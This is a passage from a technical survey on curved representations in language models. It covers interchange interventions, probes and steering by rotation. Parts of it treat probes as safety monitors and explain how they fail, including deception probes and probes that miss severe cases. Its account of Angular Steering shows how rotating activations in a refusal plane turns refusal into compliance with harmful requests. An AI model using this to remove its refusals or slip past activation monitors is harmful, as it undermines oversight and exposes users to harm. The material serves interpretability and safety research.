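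Swapping a coordinate requires an invertible map from activations to coordinates. In distributed alignment search, a common method, this map is a rotation that the experimenter trains so that the swaps succeed. A rotation is enough even for a curved variable if the curve lies in a plane that encodes no other variable, because the experimenter can swap both of the plane's coordinates. It is not enough if, for instance, the angle in the plane encodes one variable and the distance from the centre encodes another, because swapping the distance alone requires a nonlinear map.

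### The objection that a flexible map can find anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with an unrestricted map the test is empty. Their argument has five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost.
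3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

It follows that, for any algorithm that solves the task, some invertible map makes every interchange intervention succeed.

Roughly, this is because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network solves the task. By the second premise, an activation identifies its input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's value for that input and put it in the reserved coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates identify the base input and the new value. The inverse map can then look up the algorithm's answer and return an activation that leads to it. Such an activation exists by the third premise.

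The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second premise holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a Pythia language model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should answer "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the order of the names. With an eight-layer network as the map, the swaps succeeded almost perfectly at every stage of training the 410-million-parameter model, even though the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. The swaps also succeeded perfectly with random weights, which can't contain a learned algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover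 this last case, because an untrained model violates its fifth premise.

Flexible maps can also hide differences that simpler maps reveal. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, swaps with a linear map worked much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but swaps with a flexible map worked almost perfectly in all three. So a claim about where a network holds a variable depends on the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the variable is.

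Probes have the same problem, even without any intervention. A large enough probe can compute a property from other information in the activation, or memorise which inputs have it. This may not matter for a monitor if the probe works on new inputs. But a deception probe that predicts deception from the topic of the conversation is little more than a text classifier, and loses the advantage of using the model's activations.

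### Making the test informative again

The obvious reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the swaps approached perfect accuracy only late in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved. They find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They advise restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

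*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Its hypothetical example is a language model with an extra neuron that encodes the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and a second direction, which does control the verb, is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Suppose also that the map treats the sum of the two values as one coordinate and changes it by moving along the diagonal. Changing the sum for "the man" to that for "the woman" raises it from −3 to 1, which adds 2 to each value and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are" instead of "is", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

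The same paper reports such spurious features in pretrained models, in subject–verb agreement and in two-digit addition. In the toy case, changing the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb, so the effect produced by the map must come from the other direction. Real models are harder to check because no neuron is so clearly inert.

Another reply is to fit the map to natural activations without training it to make the swaps succeed. The methods of Tiblias and colleagues and of Modell fit a shape using labels but not the model's answers. If an intervention on the fitted coordinate then changes the answer as predicted, that success doesn't come from training the map to produce it. A swap can still combine a natural coordinate with an unrelated remainder to give an activation that the model never produces by itself, and the response to it may be an accident. It helps to check how far the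 edited activation lies from natural ones, especially on a strongly bent curve, where the distance between two points is much longer along the curve than in a straight line.

Control tasks measure how well a method scores when the structure it is meant to detect is absent. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them for probes in 2019. Their control task gives each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A probe that does well on the real task is more credible if it does badly on the control. The shuffled labels of Tiblias and colleagues and the shuffled numbers in the helix study are similar controls. For interchange interventions, a model with random weights is also a good control, and the eight-layer map would have failed it.

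The choice of test data also matters. The theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but accuracy was low when the names were new. For dates or character counts, one can similarly leave whole ranges of values out of the training data and test on those.

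By these standards, the evidence for the weekday circle, the number helix and the character counter is fairly good. In each case, the researchers found a small linear subspace or fitted a formula with few parameters, then intervened on it. The objection applies much more strongly to a large neural network trained directly on the desired result.

### A feature hidden on purpose

*Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, uses a network small enough to examine fully. The network predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food. At one layer, seven of these properties are encoded along directions. Entrants had to find the one that isn't and explain its geometry.

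One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the layer's 64 entries for each of the eight properties. For seven properties, both reached an AUC of about 0.99 or more. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe got 0.49, no better than chance, while the neural network got 0.99. The country property could still have been a logical combination of two others, like the exclusive-or in the previous section, but the best of the 63 combinations the solver tried matched the country label only 51.2% of the time.

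Another solver trained a probe that compressed the 64 entries to two numbers before predicting the label. In the plane of those two numbers, texts that mention a country lay near the centre and other texts lay further out. The direction from the centre encoded food and sentiment. This is the case in which a rotation can't swap one variable without also swapping the others.

The solver then moved activations towards or away from the centre, leaving their direction in the plane and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving activations inwards for texts without a country changed the model's country prediction in 82.1% of cases, and moving them outwards for texts with a country changed it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in at most 1.2% of cases. As a further check that didn't use a probe, the solver calculated which small changes to the activation would alter the model's country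 output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these directions, and they overlapped strongly with the plane the probe had found.

The first solver had instead described the geometry as a single axis shared with food. The sign of the position along this axis indicated food, and a position near zero indicated a country. The squared position alone predicted the country label with an AUC of 0.976. Predictive accuracy barely distinguishes this account from the disc account, because a disc projected onto one axis looks like a band around zero. The model is sensitive to changes in two dimensions, which favours the disc.

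This network is a constructed example, so it isn't evidence of how often language models encode a property in this way. It does show that a negative result from a linear probe may hold only at the layer tested. Linear probes couldn't read the country label at the layer the puzzle specified, but just before that layer set all negative values to zero, a linear probe could read it with 98% accuracy from 53 of the 64 entries.

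## What a linear probe can and cannot read from a curved variable

A linear probe only has to separate some values of a variable from others, and on many curves a straight cut does this well. The fact that a variable is curved therefore doesn't imply that a linear probe will miss it.

Take a variable on a circle, h = (cos θ, sin θ), and suppose that a monitor should flag every angle within δ of some centre c. The weights (cos c, sin c) give the score

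cos c · cos θ + sin c · sin θ = cos(θ − c),

which exceeds cos δ exactly when θ is less than δ away from c. One threshold therefore separates any single arc from the rest of the circle. On the weekday ring, one linear probe can pick out Wednesday and another can pick out the weekend.

On the curve (t, t²), a linear probe can also pick out any middle range, which is impossible on a straight line. With weights (a + b, −1), the score is (a + b)t − t², and

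(a + b)t − t² − ab = (t − a)(b − t).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when t lies between a and b, so the bend makes the linear probe more useful by letting it flag a range of values. For example, the probe can flag values between 0.3 and 0.5 by testing whether 0.8t − t² exceeds 0.15.

A good linear probe also doesn't show that a variable is encoded along a straight line. If values are spread evenly over half a circle, from 0° to 180°, the first coordinate, cos θ, falls steadily from 1 to −1, and the best linear formula predicts the angle with an R² of 0.986. The character counter is similar, with an R² of 0.985. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves more generally that a linear probe can recover a coordinate, such as a year or a latitude, from representations made of its sines and cosines, even when only the lower-frequency waves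 are available.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained and had random weights. The random network had bent the flat square of input pairs into a saddle. They detected this bending by also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the variance in the network's features a linear function of the two numbers explains. The share was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

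In the half-circle example, the reverse R² is 0.83. But the reverse R² also falls when the activations contain a lot of unrelated information, as a language model's activations always do, so a low value doesn't prove that the variable is encoded on a curve. The procedure in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) first tests whether the mean activations for different values differ by more than chance would explain, and only then compares candidate shapes.

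### Noise and the straight-line distance

Bending a variable makes distant values harder for a linear probe to separate, because it brings them closer together. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) models two classes as noisy clouds centred on two points of a sphere. A linear probe's performance depends on the straight-line distance between the centres, which can never exceed the sphere's diameter, however long the path along the surface is. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a linear probe can reach an AUC of at most 0.92, compared with 0.99 if the centres were 3.14 apart in a straight line.

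In the paper's simulations, kernel methods, neural networks and even an idealised detector that knew the true sphere closed essentially none of this gap when noise acted equally in all directions. This is expected because a linear score is already the best possible for separating two Gaussian clouds of equal shape. The abstract describes the limit as specific to linear probes, which the simulations do not support for this kind of noise. A nonlinear probe could close the gap only if the noise mainly moved activations along the surface.

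A linear probe's low score is also poor evidence that a variable is curved, because some of the labelled sentences may contain no sign of the attribute. Hai and Li trained probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence contained a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences did, it dropped to between 0.67 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In 49% of such pairs neither sentence has a marker, so the probe can do no better than chance. Even a probe that ranked every other pair correctly would get an AUC of 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. This limit doesn't depend on curvature and applies to nonlinear probes too.

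### Values outside the training range

A linear probe can fail badly when its training data cover only part of the curve. Suppose that an experimenter has examples at 0° and 60° and computes the difference of their means. The means are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), so the difference is (−0.5, 0.87), which has length one and points towards 120°. The score is cos(θ − 120°), with these values around the circle:

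| Angle | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With a threshold at zero, the probe separates the two training classes perfectly and also flags 120° and 180°. But 240° gets the same score as 0°. If the angle measured how severe some behaviour was, the monitor would treat the most severe case like the harmless one. The training data would not reveal this problem, because the score rises steadily between 0° and 60°. In general, a difference-of-means score fitted at two angles peaks 90° past their midpoint.

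The probe fails because of its training data. A linear probe trained on all five angles could separate 0° from the other four, for instance with the score −cos θ, which is −1 at 0° and at least −0.5 at the others. A neural network trained only at 0° and 60° might fail just as badly, because it also has no information about the rest of the circle. Without more data, the only remedy is to assume a shape, and two clusters of examples can't show whether that shape is a circle.

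This is probably the most worrying failure for monitoring, because developers often train probes on mild or artificial examples of a behaviour and hope the probes will also catch severe ones. A more extreme value gets a more extreme score when the variable is encoded along a straight line, but not necessarily when it is encoded along a curve.

### Classes that alternate along the curve

More data doesn't help a linear probe if the two classes alternate around a circle. For example, if the states at 0° and 180° are unsafe and those at 90° and 270° are safe, both class means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives the probe no direction to use.

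No other linear probe gets all four right either, because the four states form an exclusive-or pattern, rotated by 45 degrees. The centre of the circle lies halfway between the two unsafe states and also halfway between the two safe ones, so it would have to score above and below the threshold at once. Three out of four is possible: flagging everything with sin θ below 0.5 catches both unsafe states and clears 90°, but raises a false alarm at 270°. The score

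cos 2θ = h₁² − h₂²

is 1 at both unsafe states and −1 at both safe ones. It uses squares of the entries, so a polynomial probe can compute it.

A linear probe can separate two finite sets of activations exactly when no weighted average of points in one set equals a weighted average of points in the other. In the BlueDot puzzle, a linear probe cannot separate the texts that mention a country from those that don't, because the activations of the second group surround those of the first.

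A straight line crosses a flat circle at most twice, so a linear probe can pick out one flagged arc but not two separate ones. If a curve bends through more dimensions, a linear boundary can cross it more times. On the number helix's circle of period 10, for example, even and odd digits alternate ten times, and no line in that plane separates them. But the helix also has a coordinate of period 2, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe can separate them by reading that coordinate alone.

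A linear probe can also fail this way when the encoding is straight. Suppose a model stored its confidence along a line, and both very low and very high confidence were a concern. The unsafe values would lie on either side of the safe ones, so no single threshold could separate them. A linear probe could separate them if the model stored the same variable, t, as the curve (t, t²). Whether a linear probe fails therefore depends on which values belong to each class and how many dimensions the encoding uses, as much as on whether the encoding is curved.

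### Recovering the value itself

The probes so far only sorted values into two classes. Recovering the value itself is harder. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. The linear score that best fits the digit has an R² of 0.63. It gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and 5.5 for both 5 and 9. The digits 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but lie at opposite ends of the scale, and any linear score has the same value at two different angles, except at its maximum and minimum.

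Two linear probes are enough to recover the digit, though. One estimates cos θ and the other estimates sin θ. The arctangent of sin θ / cos θ gives the angle, using the signs of the two estimates to determine the quadrant. Multiplying the angle by 10/(2π) gives the digit. Researchers call this combination a circular probe.

Research on numbers illustrates the difference. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reported that the outputs of linear probes correlated strongly with the true values, but that accuracy in reconstructing those values was below 50% at every layer. The paper suggested that the encoding might be nonlinear or might just be imprecise. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) supports the nonlinear explanation. It used a separate circular probe for each digit, and in the best layer of Mistral 7B these probes reconstructed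 every number in the validation set. In Llama 3 8B, the paper also tested such probes on number words from "zero" to "fifty", which were not used to train the probes, and described the results as encouraging.

Results from *Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggest that a circular probe does not simply impose a circle on activations that don't have one. The paper applied this kind of probe to the last digit of numbers in two small transformers. Test accuracy was 84% in the model trained on nine-digit addition and 11%, about chance, in the model trained on three-digit addition. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) checked its probes on random vectors and on shuffled number embeddings, where accuracy was zero.

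A set of linear scores, one per digit, can recover the digit without an arctangent. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared four kinds of probe on sums of three-digit numbers. A single linear score performed poorly, but a circular probe, a small neural network and multi-class logistic regression all recovered the model's answer with high accuracy in the deeper layers. Multi-class logistic regression computes one linear score per digit and picks the digit with the highest score. This works because each digit occupies its own arc, and one linear probe can pick out any arc.

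### Linear field probes

*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the linear field probe, which extends the linear probe to a continuous variable. It has a weight vector Ψ(μ) for every value μ of the variable, rather than a single weight vector. Its reading of an activation h is the value μ with the highest score Ψ(μ)·h.

On the circle, the weights Ψ(φ) = (cos φ, sin φ) give the scores cos(θ − φ). The highest score is at φ = θ, so the field probe returns the same angle as the arctangent. Each weight vector responds most strongly to its own stretch of the curve, and together they tile the manifold. The weight vectors change smoothly with the value, unlike those of a dog breed classifier, which have no particular order. It should therefore be possible to construct a probe for an intermediate value from the weights for neighbouring values.

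Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of these weight vectors determines which functions of the variable can be computed linearly. On a circle, for example, any weighted sum of scores cos(θ − φ) with different φ is another wave A cos(θ − c), so no such sum equals cos 2θ, the function needed when the classes alternate.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 1B as it read long lists of random numbers and inferred their mean. In the model's activations, the inferred mean lies along a visibly curved path. The researchers trained a linear probe with one weight vector for each of nine means from 300 to 700. The probe chose the right mean in 87% of test cases at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. Weight vectors for neighbouring means were similar, and the researchers could approximate the vector for 350 from those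 for 300 and 400.

However, a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, and it looks like a case of the extrapolation failure above, but a straight line could produce the same pattern. A probe with a fixed threshold at 325 would put both 400 and 450 in the higher class and so get half of them right. AUC would distinguish between the two explanations because it measures only whether the 450s score higher than the 400s.

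High accuracy doesn't show that the variable is curved. If the variable t lies on a straight line, a field probe can give each candidate value μ the score 2μt − μ². This score equals t² − (t − μ)², so it is highest at μ = t. The probe's weight vectors all lie along one line, whereas for a variable on a circle they span a plane. The number of dimensions that the weight vectors span therefore seems a better guide to curvature than accuracy.

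The number of dimensions also depends on how the probe was trained. In the original results, it grew through the layers and dropped at the last one. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, an independent reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern with the original optimiser, but with a different optimiser the number was low at every layer. The reproduction confirmed the high accuracy and the local transfer, but the interpolated vectors matched the trained ones less closely than the paper reported, even with the original code.

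### Ordinal variables in three models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked at whether the findings about the character counter carry over to other ordered variables. They studied bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each variable, they trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on another 1,000. They also averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among these averages. The table gives the best test score in each model.

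| Variable | Values | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75% | 82% | 80% | 1–4 |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 54% | 53% | 57% | 1 |
| Number of digits, minus one | 0–8 | R² 0.54 | R² 0.55 | R² 0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that all the variables are linearly accessible in all three models, even the variables with a more complicated geometry, but the evidence is much stronger for some variables than for others. Table columns and bracket depth tell us little about whether linear probes can read curved variables. Bassi and Tomar describe both as one-dimensional manifolds like the character counter, but if one component captures over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line. The character counter needed six components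 to capture 95%. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 was clearly separate.

Indentation is a better test because its first component captured only about half of the variance in the Gemma models, so the averages can't lie on one line. The probes still reached 94 to 95% accuracy. Table rows show the same pattern at lower accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, both variables collapsed to nearly one dimension in the middle layers, with little change in accuracy. We would expect this from the circle and the parabola, since the probes for these variables were multi-class classifiers with one weight vector per value. The results don't show that a single direction could recover the indentation level.

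The bracket probes were also at least 99% accurate on their training tokens, so they had largely memorised them. Their 53 to 57% accuracy on held-out tokens is still well above the 9% expected from guessing, but the researchers suspect that the probes relied on particular bracket characters that happened to be common at certain depths.

To check where the information sits, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's components along the three main directions of variation among the averages with those of a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell by 26 to 83 percentage points across the four classification tasks, while replacing components along three random directions lowered it by at most one point. So the probes depend on a small subspace, but the experiment didn't measure the models' output, so it doesn't show whether the models use that subspace.

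Number size gave the worst results. The averages needed four or five components and showed no clear order. None of the leading sparse autoencoder features in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with size. The strong linear decodability that Bassi and Tomar report describes the training data, where R² exceeded 0.93, much better than the test data. In Gemma-2-9B, the best test result came from the first layer, and R² was negative in deeper layers, meaning the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

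Blaming curvature for this would be a mistake, because there are other possible explanations. Number size was the only variable tested with a single-score regression, which is a stricter test than a classifier with one score per value. The gap between training and test results also points to overfitting. And the models may encode numbers in a way that makes size a minor feature, since only one of the nine coordinates in the number helix grows with the number, and the others repeat. A classifier with one weight vector per size, or circular probes for the individual digits, would help distinguish these explanations.

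## Steering by adding a vector and steering by rotation

Suppose the seven weekdays sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and 360°/7 = 51.4° between neighbouring days. The steering vector from Monday to Tuesday is the difference between their positions,

v = (cos 51.4° − 1, sin 51.4°) = (−0.38, 0.78).

Adding v to Monday gives Tuesday, as intended. Friday, at 205.7°, is the point (−0.90, −0.43), and adding v moves it to (−1.28, 0.35). That point is 1.32 from the origin at an angle of about 165°, which is closest to Thursday, so v moves Friday back a day instead of forward.

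Rotation by 51.4° instead replaces each point (x, y) by

(x cos 51.4° − y sin 51.4°, x sin 51.4° + y cos 51.4°),

which takes Friday to Saturday and every other day to the next one. The table shows what adding v does to all seven days.

| Start | Angle after adding v | Length | Nearest day | Intended day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
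| Wednesday | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

The vector v points towards 115.7°, so adding it moves every day towards that angle. This moves Monday and Tuesday forwards but Friday and Saturday backwards. Increasing the strength doesn't help, because a large enough multiple of v puts all seven days near 115.7°, where the nearest day is Wednesday.

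Addition works on a circle if the vector depends on the starting point. For example, adding the difference between the Saturday and Friday representations to the Friday representation gives Saturday. Gurnee and colleagues edited the character counter in this way. But this requires reading the current value first, and avoiding that step is part of the appeal of a steering vector.

Adding a vector that takes Tuesday exactly to Friday can still cause problems at partial strength. Halfway along the straight line between them, the length is only 0.22. Suppose a later layer scores each day by the inner product with that day's position. At Friday, the score is 1 for Friday and 0.62 for its two neighbours, but at the halfway point all seven scores lie between −0.22 and 0.20, so no day is clearly favoured. Rotation from Tuesday to Friday passes through Wednesday and Thursday at full length. The model's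 normalisation wouldn't fix the halfway point, because it rescales the whole activation, of which the part in the weekday plane is only a small fraction.

Rotation must be about the centre of the ring, which the rest of the activation can shift away from the origin. If the centre is at (3, 0), Monday is at (4, 0), and a turn of 51.4° about the origin moves it to (2.49, 3.13). This is 3.2 from the ring's centre, far off the manifold. Adding v would still take Monday to Tuesday, since addition doesn't depend on where the origin is.

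### Two meanings of rotation

Rotating a weekday representation makes sense because the angle is the variable's intrinsic coordinate. Most published rotation methods instead turn the activation towards a concept direction, such as the difference of means for truthfulness, to change the activation's direction without changing its length. They don't assume a circular variable, so the concept can be linear.

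An activation of length 2 at 60° to a unit concept direction d has a component of 1 along d and 1.73 perpendicular to it. Adding 2d gives (3, 1.73), which is at 30° to d and has length 3.46. Rotating the original activation to 30° instead gives (1.73, 1), which points the same way but still has length 2.

The main argument for preserving length is that the normalisation step before each block leaves only the activation's direction. But this also means that changing the length can't harm the next block. It can still affect later blocks, because the residual stream keeps the unnormalised vector and blocks add their outputs to it. The longer the vector, the less these outputs change its direction.

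*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) steers by rotation without a circular variable, so no angle represents a value in the way that 51.4° represents Tuesday. It takes the activation from a prompt that asks for an immediate answer and rotates it to point along a direction derived from step-by-step reasoning. The activation keeps its original length, so any gain must come from the new direction.

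### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. For refusal, they build the plane as follows:

1. Record the activations of the last input token after every normalisation layer, for 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions.
2. Compute the difference of means at each of these layers.
3. Choose the difference that is most similar on average to all the others, and scale it to length one. This is the first axis, b₁.
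4. Find the main direction of variation among the differences, and remove the part along b₁. The rest, scaled to length one, is the second axis, b₂.

Let p be the projection of h onto this plane. To steer to a chosen angle θ, replace h by

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The rotation leaves everything outside the plane unchanged and preserves the activation's length. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, which here are those that lean towards refusal.

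Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 104 held-out harmful requests. As they moved θ around the circle in 10° steps, all six models went from refusing to complying and back, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. At angles in between, some answers began reluctantly and then complied, and others offered a harmless alternative. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models.

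The return to refusal after a full turn isn't evidence that refusal is circular. The component along b₁ is ‖p‖cos θ, which falls until 180° and then rises again. A model whose refusal depended only on this component would also refuse, comply and refuse again.

Vu and Nguyen also show that the older methods, addition and removal by projection, are equivalent to rotations in the plane spanned by h and the concept direction d if the length of h is then restored. Adding αd changes the component of h along d and leaves the perpendicular component alone, so the angle to d approaches 0° as α grows and 180° as α becomes very negative. Removal by projection is a rotation to exactly 90°.

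Unsurprisingly, then, carefully tuned addition did almost as well. Vu and Nguyen compared the two methods on three measures of refusal and harmfulness in each of the six models. The methods tied in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and rotation was ahead by less than 0.02 in the other two. Rotation's practical advantage is that it is easier to tune, because an angle has a limited range, whereas a suitable α depends on the length of the activations at each layer.

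The choice of plane made a clearer difference. Vu and Nguyen used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered answers, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token. With Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity never exceeded 2.7 when they rotated in the fixed plane, but reached 33.5 in the plane of h and d. In all six models, perplexity also changed less from one angle to the next in the fixed plane. Both rotations preserve length, so that can't explain the fixed plane's advantage.

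Preserving length also didn't guarantee coherent text. Without the adaptive rule, the two 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherently over a wide range of angles, and refusal phrases sometimes appeared in Chinese or other languages in response to English prompts. Even with the adaptive rule, Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks between 160° and 280°. An activation can therefore have a normal length and still lie off the manifold.

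### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate each activation directly towards the concept direction, without a fixed plane. Let ĥ be the activation scaled to length one, μ the normalised difference of means between truthful and untruthful answers, and θ the angle between ĥ and μ. The new activation is

h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ.

The fraction t sets how much of the angle the rotation covers. In the example above, with θ = 60°, a t of 0.5 would leave the activation at 30° to μ. The activation moves along a great-circle arc, which is the geodesic on a sphere.

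A gate chooses t separately for each token. It computes a score between −1 and 1 that is high when the activation points away from μ. The original formula for the score is a difference of two probabilities, but it simplifies to

δ = −tanh(κ μ·ĥ),

where κ sets how sharply the score responds. If δ is below a threshold δ₀, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise t = a(δ − δ₀)/(1 − δ₀), where a is the maximum fraction. The method treats −μ as the direction of untruthfulness, so it assumes a variable with two opposite values.

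You et al. tested the method mainly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It raised multiple-choice accuracy from 34% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 36% to 49% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, while additive steering reached 36% and 40%. They scored free-form answers by multiplying the percentage judged truthful by the percentage judged informative. The method raised this score from 48 to 55 in Llama and from 74 to 78 in Qwen, whereas additive steering raised it to 50 in Llama and lowered it to 68 in Qwen. In Llama, the method also raised accuracy from 83% to 95% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but only from 60.6% to 62.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

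These gains may come from the gate as well as the rotation. You et al. also ran the rotation without the gate and report that it still beat the additive methods. However, even the ungated version differs from addition in more than its effect on length, since it turns every activation by the same fraction of its own angle, while a fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones. Their measurements of activation length don't establish whether preserving length explains the gains. Activations for truthful and untruthful answers had nearly the same average length at all 32 layers, so length alone is a weak indicator of truthfulness, but that doesn't mean changing the length does damage.

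Strong rotation has side effects much like those of strong addition. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, You and colleagues raised the maximum fraction a at a single layer:

| Maximum fraction a | Multiple choice correct | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 38% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 86% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 97% | 12% |

At full strength, almost every answer counted as truthful, but few contained useful information. This setting would have ranked best in an evaluation based only on multiple choice or truthfulness. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which also moves activations along a sphere, reports a milder version of this trade-off. In Falcon-7B, a single large step raised the share of truthful answers from 32% to 61% and lowered the share of informative ones from 96% to 74%. With ten smaller steps,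 56% of answers were truthful and 80% were informative.

Other comparisons also favour rotation over addition, at least for particular tasks. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers models away from several categories of harm at once, and its spherical update scored higher on safety than an additive update designed to match it. Rotation still requires a good direction, though. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their experiment with a gated rotation, the best directions for steering were again closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were, in every case they could compare. They didn't test an ungated rotation, and they warn that the size of the gains partly reflects the gate.

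### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, test directly whether preserving length helps. Let r be the length of h and c the cosine of its angle to the concept direction d. With q as the unit vector perpendicular to d in the plane of h and d,

h = r(c·d + √(1 − c²)·q).

Steering can change the cosine, the length or both. Aparin and Gaintseva compare six methods of doing this. Here, γ is a chosen target for the cosine.

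| Method | New activation | Keeps the length? | Same cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αd, with one α for all tokens | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | h + αd, rescaled to length r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αd, with α chosen for each token to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r(γd + √(1 − γ²)q) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned towards d by the same angle for all tokens | Yes | No |
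| Scaled spherical steering | βr(γd + √(1 − γ²)q) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The spherical steering in this table rotates every token to the same final cosine. The method of You and colleagues rotates each token by a gated fraction of its own angle, so the results below don't test it directly.

Matched addition and spherical steering give activations that point in the same direction but can differ in length. For an activation perpendicular to d and a target of γ = 0.7, matched addition leaves the perpendicular part unchanged and adds 0.98r along d, which makes the activation 1.40 times as long. Spherical steering keeps the length at r by shrinking the perpendicular part to 71%. At γ = 0.3 the difference is small, because matched addition lengthens the activation by only 5%.

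Aparin and Gaintseva tested five Llama and Qwen chat models, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-9B, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and two sets of film reviews labelled for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they computed d as the difference of means over 256 pairs of examples, then steered every token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

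They first trained linear probes on the raw activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the first two kinds of probe differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, their accuracies were 92.5% and 92.4%. Probes trained only on the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. The pattern also holds for Gemma, whose activations vary much more in length between prompts than those of the other models. So direction carries nearly all the information that a linear probe can use about these concepts. These results don't show whether the concepts are curved, because all four datasets have only two classes.

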